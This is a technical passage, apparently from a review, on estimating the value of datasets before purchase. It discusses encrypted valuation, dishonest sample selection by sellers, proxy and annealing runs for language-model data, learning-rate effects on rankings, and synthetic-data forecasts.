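Wang and colleagues' SecDVA method tests the seller's data against the buyer's own model and task. It estimates the effect of training without carrying it out, because training under encryption is extremely slow. Training a network of only four layers takes more than three and a half hours, even with weaker security.

It treats the model as approximately linear near its present state, which makes it possible to calculate the direction and distance that training on a given dataset would move the model's parameters. Let s be the movement that the seller's data would cause and b the movement that the buyer's test data would cause. The useful part of s is the part that points along b, and as a fraction of b it is

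(s · b) / (b · b).

If b is 5 units long and the seller's data would move the model 3 units in that direction and 4 at right angles to it, the fraction is 3/5, or 0.6, because the movement at right angles is ignored. SecDVA combines this fraction with the model's remaining errors on the test data to value the seller's data. To save time, it compares examples mainly within batches of 32 and uses a sample of 1% of the dataset to correct for what this leaves out.

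The buyer and seller both learn the final value, but the seller doesn't learn the buyer's model or test data, and the buyer doesn't see the seller's examples. A trading platform supplies random numbers that speed up the encryption. The platform must follow the rules and not collude with either side, and Wang and colleagues think a large cloud company would have commercial reasons to comply. The protocol detects a buyer or seller who departs from the agreed calculation.

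In 18 image-recognition comparisons that Wang and colleagues ran without encryption, SecDVA's values had a correlation of between 0.83 and 0.97 with the measure they took as the true value. No other method was as consistent, and some had strongly negative correlations in certain comparisons. These results are not directly comparable with SecureKL's much lower correlation of −0.18. Each of the 18 correlations used only five or six datasets, many of which differed as plainly as photographs do from sketches. Wang and colleagues also took the true value from an adapted measure of how well learning transfers between tasks, whereas Fuentes and colleagues used the actual change in a model's score.

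SecDVA's value is proportional to the expected change in the model's outputs, so the hospital team can use it to rank three archives but not to predict whether the best one would cut the error by 3.2 points or by 0.3. The team would need some purchases with known results to convert these values into error reductions.

Valuing one batch of data for a large model under encryption takes about two hours. If a batch is 32 examples, as in the other experiments, an archive of 10,000 scans would take 26 days on a single processor thread. Running many batches at once would shorten this considerably, but Wang and colleagues simulated a very fast local connection, and two hospitals in different cities would have a slower one. Testing a few hundred randomly chosen scans looks practical now.

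### When the seller picks the sample

A seller who knows that a buyer will judge an archive by 200 scans has a reason to pick the 200 best. Projektor would then forecast the score as if the whole archive were as good as those scans. Kang and colleagues assume in a footnote that sellers supply their data honestly, and the DataPerf challenge also takes the sellers' statistics as true. Fuentes and colleagues assume that no hospital acts maliciously, so SecureKL protects the records from a curious partner but does not stop a partner from entering false ones.

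To keep the seller from choosing the pilot sample, a broker or regulator who has the full archive can draw it at random, with every scan equally likely to appear. The sample will still miss rare conditions by chance, but it will not systematically make the archive look better than it is. This requires the seller to trust the broker or regulator with the full archive.

Kang and colleagues suggest a check that needs no broker. After the purchase, the buyer has the whole dataset and can calculate how likely a random draw was to produce the pilot sample. If 10% of the archive's labels turn out to be wrong, the chance that 200 randomly drawn scans would all be correctly labelled is less than one in a billion. Subtler selection is harder to prove. If a condition appears in one scan in 1,000, a random sample of 200 will contain three or more examples about once in 900 draws. Such a sample is suspicious,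 but a buyer who checks hundreds of conditions should expect to find an occasional result this unlikely even when the seller is honest. The buyer can also run the check only after paying, so it deters a seller only if the contract provides for a refund or a penalty.

SecDVA deals with the problem before payment by using a cryptographic commitment, a code that the seller calculates from the dataset and publishes. The code reveals nothing about the contents, but the seller can't later produce a different dataset that matches it. The protocol checks the data against the code during the test, and the buyer can check the delivered data in the same way after the sale. For a 32-megabyte dataset, the check during the test takes about 0.002 seconds, compared with 119 seconds for an earlier method that is also more likely to miss a mismatch.

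A seller can still discard its worst scans before making a commitment, but the buyer then receives the improved dataset, because the data tested are the data sold. Fabricated or duplicated examples are more worrying because a seller could design them to do well on a known test. Wang and colleagues reduce this risk by hiding the buyer's model and test data. Commitment also works with pilot samples. The seller commits to the whole archive, the two sides generate random numbers together and use them to select scans, and the seller reveals those scans. Neither side can steer the choice, and no broker has to hold the archive.

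None of this helps with scans that the other hospital has yet to take, because a seller can only commit to data that exist. A team buying a continuing supply could instead draw a random sample from each delivery before paying for it, and stop buying when the scans no longer improve the model.

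## Small training runs as tests of language-model data

Unlike a team building a classifier of scans, the developer of a large language model usually can't train the model dozens of times. Most of a language model's learning happens in pretraining, a long first stage in which it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. In *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training*, Ostapenko, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 1.2 trillion tokens. This took three weeks on 64 H100 chips, or 32,500 chip-hours. Repeating it for 25 candidate datasets would take almost a year and a half on the same chips. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024, needed more than 700 times as much computation as the single 7-billion-parameter run.

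Developers therefore test data with one of two kinds of smaller training runs. In the first, they train a small proxy model from scratch on each candidate dataset, hoping that the dataset that produces the best small model will also produce the best large one. In the second, called an annealing run, they briefly continue training a partly trained large model with the candidate data mixed in. During this period, they lower the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters, to zero.

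### Picking the better of two corpora

Measuring how often proxy models choose correctly requires running the full comparison as well. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) did this at a modest scale. It used 25 training corpora from well-known collections of web text, including variants that differed in filtering strictness, deduplication or mix of sources. For each corpus, it trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random starts per size. Training all 1,050 models took about 820,000 H100-hours.

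The 25 corpora form 300 pairs. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs in which the corpus that gives the better small model also gives the better 1-billion-parameter model, judged by the average score on ten multiple-choice tests. Random guessing would be right for 50% of pairs, and models with 150 million parameters were right for about 80%. Every model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so a 150-million-parameter model has 0.15 times the parameters and 0.15 times the tokens of the 1-billion-parameter model, and training it takes about 2% of the computation.

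An accuracy of 80% means about 60 wrong choices out of 300, but not all of them would matter much. Decision accuracy counts a wrong choice between two nearly equal corpora the same as one between a good corpus and a bad one. Some pairs may not have a clear winner. For some corpora, 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random start had scores with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points on most tests.

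Magnusson and colleagues also fitted curves to the scores of models of several sizes and extrapolated each corpus's score to 1 billion parameters. None of the eight versions they tried led to better decisions than ranking the corpora at a single size with the same amount of compute. This is surprising because the corpora's curves often crossed, and researchers cannot tell from a ranking at one size that one corpus will overtake another. The extrapolations probably introduced about as many errors as they removed.

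The computation needed to choose a corpus reliably depends heavily on the test. For ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, proxy models were useful with 100,000 times less computation than the target. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only models that worked much better than chance were partly trained copies of the target itself. A test is useful when different corpora produce widely different scores and repeated runs on the same corpus produce similar ones.

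### Measuring models too small to answer the questions

Small models often fail the tests that developers care about, and two models that fail get the same accuracy score even if one gives the right answer a probability of 20% and the other 5%. When Magnusson and colleagues scored small models by that probability instead, they could choose correctly between datasets more than 80% of the time on several tests, including two programming tests, with 0.01% of the target model's computation. The change made no difference on two math tests.

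Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, go a step further and use worked solutions. The small model reads a solution written by an expert, which can be a person or a stronger model, and at every token the researchers check how well the model would have predicted what comes next. The score is a weighted average,

score = Σ_t w_t m_t / Σ_t w_t,

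where m_t measures the prediction at token t and w_t is the importance of that token. In the best version for choosing corpora, m_t is 1 if the expert's token is among the model's five likeliest and 0 otherwise, and common tokens have more weight. On the 25 DataDecide corpora, this version made more than 85% of the choices correctly with about 1/100,000 of the target's computation. Ordinary test scores needed more than a tenth of the target's computation to do as well.

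A developer would probably get somewhat lower accuracy on new corpora, because Patel and colleagues picked the best of 80 such scores after seeing how each performed, and a developer would have to choose one without that information. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that no single score is best in every setting. They also have not shown that the method can choose pretraining data for difficult reasoning tasks, because no one has trained a comparable set of models for those tasks.

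Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, found similar agreement between small and large models using different data. They trained models on ten datasets, six of which came from single sources such as Wikipedia, and measured loss on six test sets. The datasets generally ranked in much the same order for models with 57 million parameters as for models with 760 million, although the smaller models used 175 times less computation. On some tests the agreement was high even though the small models' answers were no better than guesses. With 370 times less computation, the agreement held on four test sets but was weaker on SQuAD (reading comprehension) and TriviaQA (factual knowledge).

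The same researchers also used proxies to select individual training examples for the 760-million-parameter model. All the proxies gave much better results than random selection, but the benefit was already starting to shrink when a proxy used a quarter of the target's computation. Comparing whole sources therefore seems to work with much smaller proxies than choosing examples within a source does, although the two experiments measured success differently.

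### Why a change of learning rate can reverse a ranking

In all these experiments, the researchers trained models of the same size with the same settings on every dataset. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that this is the wrong comparison. Before a company trains a large model, its engineers tune the settings to the chosen dataset, so the company wants the dataset that performs best when each dataset is given its own best settings. When the settings are fixed, one dataset can do worse than another just because the settings suit the other dataset better.

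The learning rate matters most. Wang and colleagues trained a model with 125 million parameters on DCLM, a popular web corpus, and on a version of it with stricter removal of duplicates. They used two similar learning rates that a practitioner might reasonably choose. DCLM gave better results on both validation loss and a set of standard tests at the lower rate, but the stricter version did better on both at the higher rate.

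A single training step is enough to explain how this can happen. Let g be the gradient of the training loss, the direction in which changing the parameters would raise that loss fastest, and let v be the gradient of the validation loss. A step with learning rate η moves the parameters by −ηg and changes the validation loss by approximately

−η (v · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg,

where H describes how the validation loss curves around the model's present state. The first term is the benefit of moving in a useful direction, and it is large when the training data push the model the same way the validation data would. The second term is usually a cost, because the slope changes along the way and a long step can overshoot. Halving the learning rate halves the first term but quarters the second, so at very small rates only the first term matters.

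Suppose dataset A has v · g = 1 and gᵀHg = 4, while dataset B has 0.8 and 1:

| Learning rate | Fall in validation loss with A | Fall in validation loss with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.080 | 0.075 |
| 0.2 | 0.120 | 0.140 |
| Best rate for each dataset | 0.125 | 0.320 |

A wins at a rate of 0.1 and B wins at 0.2.

Wang and colleagues recommend training the proxies with a learning rate so small that the second term hardly matters. The last row of the table raises a difficulty for this advice. B is much better when each dataset has its own best rate, but a tiny rate would favour A. The one-step argument explains why rankings reverse, but not why the ranking at a tiny rate should be the right one. Wang and colleagues support that claim with a proof and experiments. The proof covers random-feature models, which are much simpler than language models. If such a model is wide enough and the rate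 is small enough, its ranking of two datasets very probably matches their ranking in an infinitely wide model, which stands in for a large, well-tuned one.

The experiments are more persuasive. Wang and colleagues built 23 datasets that differed in their sources, filtering and removal of duplicates, and tuned the large models separately for each. They then compared how the datasets ranked with small models and with large ones, using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was below 0.75 for all three kinds of small model with standard learning rates, but above 0.92 with sufficiently small rates. Using a standard rate to choose the top few datasets could also result in a large model with a validation loss more than 0.25 higher than with the best dataset.

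The suggested rule of thumb is a learning rate 10 to 100 times smaller than usual, typically between 0.00001 and 0.000001. This requires no extra compute, so a developer who only needs to rank datasets has good reason to try it. It is less useful for estimating the size of a gain, because a model trained at such a low rate learns much less than it could, and its loss doesn't predict the large model's loss. The evidence comes from more than 20,000 training runs but covers target models only up to 1 billion parameters.

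These results also affect how much readers can rely on DataDecide's 80% figure. Magnusson and colleagues adjusted the learning rate to model size but not to the dataset, for both proxy and target models. Their figure therefore measures how well small models predict large ones under settings shared across datasets, and Wang and colleagues warn that the conclusions may be specific to those settings.

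### Rankings that change with the length of training

Even with ideal settings, the best dataset for a short run may not be the best for a long one. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), an unfiltered pool of web text overtook filtered versions of the same pool once the model was large enough and trained for long enough, although the researchers extrapolated some of the crossing points. *InfoLaw* (2026) fits a formula for the best mixture of data and likewise predicts that the mixture should shift from quality towards diversity as models and budgets grow.

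*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) concludes that breadth works better at small scales and quality at large ones. This only seems to contradict the point above, because "scale" there means the amount of data available. In one comparison, text between the 95th and 99th percentiles of quality did best until about 14 billion tokens of training, when the broader band from the 90th to the 99th overtook it. With ten times as much data available, the narrower band led throughout. When repetition was equal, higher quality always gave lower loss.

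Repetition seems to explain the apparent conflict among the three papers. A long run on a small, excellent source has to repeat the text many times, and the model learns less from each repetition. A short run ends before this happens, so its results overstate the value of small sources.

A developer might try to correct for this by shrinking the source along with the run. If the full run would make four passes over a source of 10 billion tokens, a run 1% as long could make four passes over 100 million of those tokens. But Wang and colleagues studied only training without repetition, and they regard designing proxies for repeated data as an open problem.

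Small models sometimes rank datasets in the same order as larger ones. *FLUX* (2026), which introduces a web corpus of that name, compares it with two others, DCLM and FineWeb. At 530 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, models trained on FLUX had the highest average score, followed by those trained on DCLM and then FineWeb. FLUX's lead over DCLM was 1.1 points at both of the smaller sizes. Results on individual tests were less stable. On ARC Easy, FLUX led DCLM by 2.1 points at 530 million parameters but trailed it by 1.5 at 1 billion. Developers therefore have less reason to trust a small proxy for one particular skill than for an average score.

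### Annealing runs

Proxy models are a poor test of data for skills that small models lack, such as mathematics. An annealing run avoids this problem by starting from a model that is already capable. It then lowers the learning rate to zero, which lets the model's parameters settle and makes its scores more informative. At higher rates, large steps keep the parameters moving around, so scores from the middle of training are hard to interpret.

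Meta used annealing runs to judge small specialised datasets for Llama 3 in 2024. It took a half-trained model with 8 billion parameters and trained it on 40 billion more tokens, 30% from the new dataset and 70% from the usual mixture. This took less computation than fitting scaling curves for every small dataset. Meta also found that a result for one model may not carry over to a larger one. Annealing on the practice problems of two mathematics benchmarks raised the 8-billion-parameter model's scores by 24.0% and 6.4%, but the gains for the 405-billion-parameter model were negligible.

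The Allen Institute for AI shortened these tests for its OLMo 2 models and called the shorter versions microanneals. A microanneal mixes the candidate data with a roughly equal amount of general web text and usually lasts less than 10 billion tokens. The institute ran 19 of them to choose mathematics data, using 130 billion tokens in all, which is less than three full annealing runs of 50 billion tokens each would use.

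One set of microanneals for OLMo 2 compared two forms of the same mathematics problems. The model initially scored 28.5% on 200 grade-school word problems. It scored 25.0% after training on problems with solutions in computer code, a drop that could be chance, and 65.5% after training on a version that another model had rewritten as conversation. The second run was about twice as long, but that alone is unlikely to explain the 40-point difference. A buyer who tested only the code version would have rejected material that was very valuable when rewritten as conversation.

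*Olmo 3* (2025) made the procedure more systematic:

1. Take 5 billion tokens from the candidate source and 5 billion from the web.
2. Anneal the model on this mixture.
3. Anneal another copy of the model on 10 billion tokens of web text alone.
4. Compare the two scores.

The third step is important because annealing can raise scores without any new data. In the OLMo 2 experiments, annealing on the original pretraining mixture raised the average score on one group of tests from 69.6 to 74.0. A developer who compared scores only before and after annealing would have credited those 4.4 points to the candidate data. The Olmo 3 team did not always follow its own rule and reports the gains from mathematics data relative to the model before annealing.

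For mathematics alone, the team considered 25 sources in 80 microanneals and kept five. At the standard length, 80 runs would use 800 billion tokens, more than an eighth of the 6 trillion planned for pretraining. Testing many sources can therefore take substantial compute, even though each run takes little.

Promising sources then went into integration tests, which are annealing runs of 100 billion tokens on a whole candidate mixture. These reveal conflicts between sources that separate tests don't show. A mixture with extra mathematics, code and worked reasoning scored higher than the final mixture on mathematics (60.8 against 57.3) but lower on non-scientific multiple-choice questions (69.6 against 77.4).

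One result suggests that testing a dataset at only one training length can be misleading. Training on 5 billion tokens of CraneCode, a dataset of rewritten computer programs, raised the model's score on a programming test by 5.0 points, compared with 10.3 points for the dataset that CraneCode imitated. Training on 12.5 billion tokens of CraneCode raised the score by 13.5 points.

### Measuring a source at several budgets

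Ostapenko and colleagues replace the single microanneal with a series of runs and fit a curve to the results. Their intended user is a buyer such as a pharmaceutical company that wants a better model for drug discovery. The company could filter published papers, pay for synthetic chemistry text or buy an expensive database, and it has to choose before it has much data from any of these sources.

They started from their 7-billion-parameter model when its learning rate had fallen to half its peak, and did annealing runs of six lengths, from 2.1 billion to 75 billion tokens. In each run, 10% of the tokens came from the source under test and 90% from the usual pretraining mixture, so each run included between 210 million and 7.5 billion tokens from the source.

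For each length they also made a run without the source. The utility of dataset D is the difference between the two:

U(D) = S_base − S_D,

where S_D is the model's error after the run with D and S_base is its error after the equally long run without it. This is a marginal gain, with the pretraining mixture as the data the buyer already holds. For multiple-choice questions they measured error by the Brier score, the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. It changes more smoothly than accuracy, so a curve fits it better.

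The two main sources compared in medicine were filtered web text and rephrased text. The filtered text consisted of web pages that a trained classifier rated above a threshold for their medical content. For the rephrased text, a small language model rewrote highly rated pages in several styles, including questions and answers.

The rephrased text gave better results at small training budgets, but its returns diminished as the budget grew. Results from the filtered text kept improving and overtook it. A buyer who ran only a short test would have bought the wrong source. A similar but weaker reversal occurred between two synthetic mathematics datasets.

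Ostapenko and colleagues think the rephrased text fell behind because it was repetitive. It contained fewer distinct phrases than the filtered text, and all of it came from 1 million original pages, so the more of it they used, the more it repeated the same material. When the researchers kept only the highest-scoring pages of the filtered text, the model did worse than with no medical source at all, apparently because those pages were too alike.

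The reversal is good evidence against relying on one short run, but exactly where it occurs is uncertain. Rephrasing was so expensive that the longest run with rephrased text contained only 3.8 billion tokens of the source, so any comparison beyond that depends on the fitted curve. Each source had only one run at each length, and the short runs with rephrased text were especially noisy. There were also no runs with a share other than 10% or a different starting point, either of which might change the results.

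The format of the test also affected the results. Ostapenko and colleagues took Wikipedia articles unrelated to medicine and added questions in the style of a well-known multiple-choice exam. Training on these greatly improved the model's score on medical questions in that format. When the researchers instead measured the probability the model gave to each answer as a continuation of the question, the improvement disappeared, because the model had learned how to take the exam without learning any more medicine. Sellers can add exam-style questions to almost any text, so buyers can protect themselves by testing in at least two formats.

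A fair comparison must also account for the computation needed to produce each source's data. Ostapenko and colleagues plot utility against this computation, and again against the total for producing the data and training on it. The first plot suits a company that will reuse the data in many models, and the second suits one that has a single compute budget for production and training.

The estimate of $500,000 to $1 million for generating 100 billion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model looks too high. The figures given for it imply 1.4 × 10²² operations. At 300 trillion operations a second, that would take 13,000 chip-hours and cost about $26,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Real systems usually generate text more slowly than this rate, so the true cost could be considerably higher.

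How much testing is worthwhile depends on the price of the data. Six annealing runs use 147 billion tokens. At the speed Ostapenko and colleagues report, that takes about 4,100 H100-hours, or $8,000 at the same hourly price. The runs without the source are an additional expense, but they can be reused for every candidate. The $8,000 is small compared with a $1 million purchase, but it is almost a third of the price of a $26,000 dataset.

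### Data for post-training

After pretraining, developers refine a language model with examples of good answers or with rewards for correct ones. This stage, called post-training, uses much less data than pretraining, and the datasets developers consider for it often cover particular languages or skills. *Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training* proposes a way to value these datasets from small previews, without training a model on every combination of them.

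The method uses the same expansion that explains the effect of the learning rate. For each candidate i, the buyer computes the average gradient g_i over the preview, and computes g for the buyer's own task in the same way. The product g_i · g measures how far the candidate would push the model in a useful direction. The product g_i · g_j measures how far two candidates would push it in the same direction as each other, and so how redundant they are. The buyer then finds the weights w_i that minimise

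½ Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j (g_i · g_j) − λ Σ_i w_i (g_i · g),

where λ is a positive constant and the absolute values of the weights may add up to no more than a fixed limit. The second sum rewards usefulness and the first penalises redundancy. A candidate with a negative weight is one that the method expects to do harm.

For example, suppose the buyer's task has the gradient (1, 1), two identical candidate datasets have (1, 0.1), and a third has (0, 1). Their dot products with the task's gradient are 1.1, 1.1 and 1, so ranking by usefulness alone would choose the two identical datasets. With λ = 1, the method can instead give one of them a weight of 1 and the third dataset a weight of 0.9, which reproduces the task's gradient exactly.

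In experiments on several languages, accounting for redundancy consistently improved the best result, but often by very little. On general knowledge in Danish, the best selection scored 46.24 and the best random selection 46.15. On mathematics in Thai, the scores were 41.6 and 38.4. *Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training* also reports that a buyer can calculate the weights on a small model and use them for a larger one. In an instruction-following test, weights from a 1-billion-parameter model improved the result for a 70-billion-parameter model by 1.1 points over the same method without the redundancy penalty.

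A more direct check compared predicted and actual gains for all 56 ways of choosing three languages out of eight to help with Danish. Predictions from the best version of the method had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the actual gains. That version placed four of the ten best combinations in its top ten, where chance would give about two. Predictions from three simpler versions had no statistically significant relation to the actual gains. The method is therefore better suited to eliminating redundant datasets than to predicting how much a purchase will help.

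The preview can be very small, which makes the method practical for a buyer who has not yet paid. The error in the weights shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of preview examples, according to a theorem in the paper. But a larger preview may not always give a better choice. In one experiment, the advantage over the simpler method disappeared when the preview grew to 64 examples per dataset. The researchers suggest that the candidates' gradients then overwhelmed the signal from the task.

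### What a seller has to hand over

The other tests need far more text. A standard microanneal uses 5 billion tokens of the candidate data, roughly 40,000 long books. A proxy model with 150 million parameters, trained as in DataDecide, uses 15 billion tokens, and even one with 4 million parameters uses 400 million. Few sellers would supply that much as a free sample. They would not have to in a protected test, but they would still need to have the text and to agree with the buyer on who pays for the computing.

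Each test measures the value of the tokens the developer already has. Applying the result to the rest of the source, like extrapolating a learning curve, assumes that the rest is similar, which is often false even when the seller is honest. Someone who filters the web usually tests the pages above some threshold and has to lower it to get more. Someone who rephrases a fixed set of pages eventually runs out of new ways to word them. In both cases, the later tokens are worth less than those tested. A series of runs can detect the decline only if it begins within the sample.

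A random sample from the entire source avoids part of this problem, but a company that plans to commission new text from specialists has nothing to sample. It cannot test the text with a proxy model or an annealing run until the first batch arrives.

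## Using synthetic data to forecast the gain from real data

A buyer can't train on data that nobody has collected, but it may be possible to train on an imitation. Suppose the hospital team is thinking of commissioning 10,000 scans from a new type of scanner and has 100 early ones as a pilot sample. The team could make synthetic scans with a physics simulator of the scanner, or with a generative model fitted to the 100. It would then add growing numbers of them to its own data D, train a model each time and record the score. If Ŝₙ is a set of n synthetic scans and Sₙ the n real scans it stands in for, the team would use

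V(D ∪ Ŝₙ) − V(D) as a forecast of V(D ∪ Sₙ) − V(D).

The procedure is a relative of simulation from a prior, with a generator in place of the prior.

### A forecast instead of extra training data

Most research on synthetic data has a different aim, which is to improve a model by training it on the synthetic examples and keeping the result. Liu, El Kababji and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Augmenting Small Samples*, tested this on tables of health records. Synthetic patients helped mainly when the original dataset was small and its model weak. On seven small datasets the AUC always rose, in one case from 0.51 to 0.73. (Liu and colleagues had picked these seven as good candidates.)

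None of those datasets included new patients. Liu and colleagues think the synthetic records worked as regularisation, adding variety that kept the model from fitting the quirks of a few patients. A buyer who used the rise from 0.51 to 0.73 as a forecast would therefore be measuring how much more a model could learn from the existing patients' data. New patients might add far more or far less.

### What the forecast assumes

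The forecast works only if the synthetic data resemble the real data in the features the model learns from, and if gains on the synthetic data carry over to real tests. Both conditions must also hold for a dataset as large as the planned purchase.

It is hard to make realistic synthetic data from a small pilot. Treppner, Salas-Bastos and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic single cell RNA sequencing data from small pilot studies*, drew pilots of 384 to 2,304 cells from larger datasets of gene activity, fitted generators to the pilots and produced as many synthetic cells as the full dataset contained. The generators made too many cells of the common types and missed rarer ones. One generator, which worked from repeated copies of the pilot cells, exaggerated chance patterns in the pilot so much that it sometimes did worse than adding random noise to the copies.

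Some errors of this kind can look like improvements. In the sparser datasets, synthetic cells from one family of generators formed the most clearly separated clusters when the pilot was smallest. Treppner and colleagues suggest that the smallest pilots left out some cell types almost entirely, leaving fewer clusters to separate. A classifier trained and tested on such cells would be solving an easier problem than the real one, so the forecast would be too high.

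Whether gains on synthetic tests carry over to real ones depends heavily on the generator. In *Synthetic Data for Model Selection*, Shoshan, Bhonker and colleagues (2023) trained 170 classifiers of everyday photographs and ranked them by error on synthetic images, then by error on real ones. The two rankings had correlations of 0.97 and 0.98 with two good generators, but −0.19 and 0.14 with two poor ones, which made the poor generators' rankings useless for predicting the real ones.

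The paper also gives a condition under which a ranking is safe. Let Δₛ be the difference in error between two models on synthetic data and Δᵣ the difference on real data. Then

Δₛ − Δᵣ ≤ δ,

where δ is the total variation between the two distributions, a measure of how much they differ. If one model leads by at least δ on synthetic data, it cannot be behind on real data. The estimates of δ were 3.5% and 8.7% for the good generators, and 43% and 34% for the poor ones. The hospital team is looking for a gain of 3.2 points, so even a generator with a δ of 3.5% would not guarantee that a gain of that size was real. But this is a worst case, and Shoshan and colleagues call the bound loose. The generator with a δ of 8.7% had the correlation of 0.98.

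This experiment ranked models trained on the same images, but a buyer wants to compare amounts or kinds of data. Errors on synthetic images also generally differed from errors on real ones, so the method can identify the better model but not how much better it is. The good generators had also learned from up to 50,000 real images, rather than 100. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025) addresses the harder problem of estimating a model's actual error from synthetic test data, which is closer to what a buyer wants to know.

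Some real test data is still necessary. In *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) point out a circular problem. People turn to synthetic data because they lack data from the population they care about, but without such data they can't check whether the synthetic data helped. They think the problem is manageable if the developer has hundreds of real examples for validation, even when training would need thousands. The hospital team's 500 validation scans would probably be enough if they came from the new scanner. If they all came from the old one, the team would be measuring performance on the wrong scanner.

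### The information objection

The strongest reason for doubt is that a generator fitted only to a pilot sample holds no information about the source beyond that sample and the generator's own built-in assumptions. The data processing inequality makes this precise. Huang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models*, state it in terms of Fisher information, which measures how precisely a dataset can pin down an unknown quantity θ. If I(θ) is the information in one real example and the generator learned from N of them, then

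information in the synthetic data ≤ N × I(θ),

however many synthetic examples the generator produces. They compare this to enlarging a photograph, which yields more pixels but no more resolution. A million synthetic scans made from 100 real ones cannot show the team what a condition looks like if none of the 100 patients had it.

Such a generator can still be useful for forecasting. The buyer needs to know how fast a model learns from data of this kind, and a pilot sample contains some information about that. The synthetic data does not need to contain what a model would learn from the real data.

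Suppose a buyer wants to estimate an average from measurements with a variance of 1. The buyer has a pilot of 100, fits a bell curve to it and draws synthetic measurements from the curve. These are the expected squared errors of an average calculated from new measurements alone:

| New measurements | Real data | Synthetic data, checked against the true average | Synthetic data, checked against the generator's average |
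|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 | 0.0100 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0110 | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.0001 |

The synthetic data reproduce the real learning curve when their error is measured against the generator's average. Their error against the true average never falls below the pilot's, which was 0.0100. In practice the buyer has to estimate the variance from the pilot. With 100 measurements that estimate is typically off by about 14%, so the forecast would be off by the same percentage at every size, which is very good for a hundredfold extrapolation.

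The synthetic data forecast works here because the real data does follow a bell curve. Nobody can write down the right distribution for medical scans, and if the generator leaves out a rare condition, it will produce a smooth and convincing learning curve for a hospital where that condition never occurs.

### Why synthetic data stop helping

Huang and colleagues observed the pattern in the table's third column on a real problem. They study how an energy difference inside a molecule fluctuates over time, which normally takes long and expensive physics simulations. They fitted a generator to 0.1 nanoseconds of simulation, used it to produce much longer records, and compared statistics of those records with a reference of 10 nanoseconds. (The "real" data here are therefore themselves simulated, but by the full physics.)

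The error stopped falling after about 4 nanoseconds of synthetic data, but it kept falling as real data was added. Training on only 0.25 to 0.50 nanoseconds of real data gave the same accuracy as training on about 4 nanoseconds or more of synthetic data.

So the generator did improve on the 0.1 nanoseconds it learned from, by the equivalent of 2.5 to 5 times as much data. Huang and colleagues attribute this to smoothing. A fitted generator irons out some of the accidents in a short record, at the price of some systematic error. They divide the error of an estimate made from synthetic data into three parts:

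error = sampling error + variation between fitted generators + bias².

More synthetic data can remove only the sampling error. The other two parts of the error remain, and their size depends on the pilot and the generator.

A buyer who used the synthetic curve as a forecast would badly underestimate the gain from real data. They would expect no gain from going from 4 to 10 nanoseconds, and would expect 4 nanoseconds of real data to be about as good as half a nanosecond actually is. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, since the range of 0.25 to 0.50 comes from four generators fitted to the same short record, and another record might have given a different range. The experiment measured the error of statistics, not of a classifier, but the same division of the error into parts suggests that a classifier's error on real cases would also have a floor.

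Synthetic data can also go from helping to hurting. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection*, work out the effect of adding them to real data in a linear model. Suppose the synthetic data are wrong about some relationship by as much as the standard error of the buyer's present estimate of it. Their formula then gives the share of the buyer's present error that each kind of data would remove:

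| Data added, relative to what the buyer has | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| The same amount | 50% | 25% |
| Nine times as much | 90% | 9% |

With nine times as much synthetic data, the systematic error outweighs what the buyer had learned from real examples. Ba and colleagues show that the best amount of synthetic data can be zero, finite or unlimited, depending on how wrong the labels are. So if a forecaster's curve bends down at 5,000 synthetic scans, the generator's errors may have started to dominate at a size where real scans would still be useful.

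Testing on real validation scans makes the forecast too low because of the generator's error floor. Testing on synthetic scans removes that floor, but the forecast will be too high if the generator has left out the hard cases. Running both tests would at least show the team how far apart the two forecasts are.

### Planning sequencing studies

The closest thing to a working version of the proposal comes from genomics, where each patient's sample is expensive. In *Optimizing sample size for supervised machine learning with bulk transcriptomic sequencing*, Qi, Wang and Qin (2025) introduce a pair of programs. SyNG-BTS fits a generator to a pilot sample of gene-activity measurements. SyntheSize then uses it as follows:

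1. Generate synthetic datasets of several sizes.
2. Use each one to train a classifier and assess its accuracy.
3. Fit a power law with a floor to the results, giving more weight to the larger sizes.
4. Read off the accuracy at the planned size.

They tested the method on classifying two subtypes of breast cancer. They set aside 100 patients of each subtype to draw a real learning curve, and used the others as the pilot. For three kinds of classifier, the synthetic curves matched the real ones closely with microRNA data (short molecules that regulate genes) and somewhat less well with ordinary RNA data. With microRNA, accuracy began to level off at about 50 patients per subtype.

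This is the best direct evidence that the proposal can work, but the test was easy. The pilot and the real curve came from the same study, so nothing had changed between them, and the real curve stopped at 100 patients per subtype. The data already existed when Qi and colleagues made the comparison.

Qi and colleagues' second example is closer to what a buyer would face. The pilot had 152 kidney-cancer patients treated with the drug nivolumab, of whom 39 had responded. The synthetic curves levelled off at about 200 patients per group, roughly five times the number of responders in the pilot, and the forecast was not compared with a larger set of real patients. The curves may have levelled off because gene activity can predict the response only so well, or equally because the generator had only 39 responders to learn from. The curves would look the same in either case, but buying more real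 data could be worthwhile only in the second.

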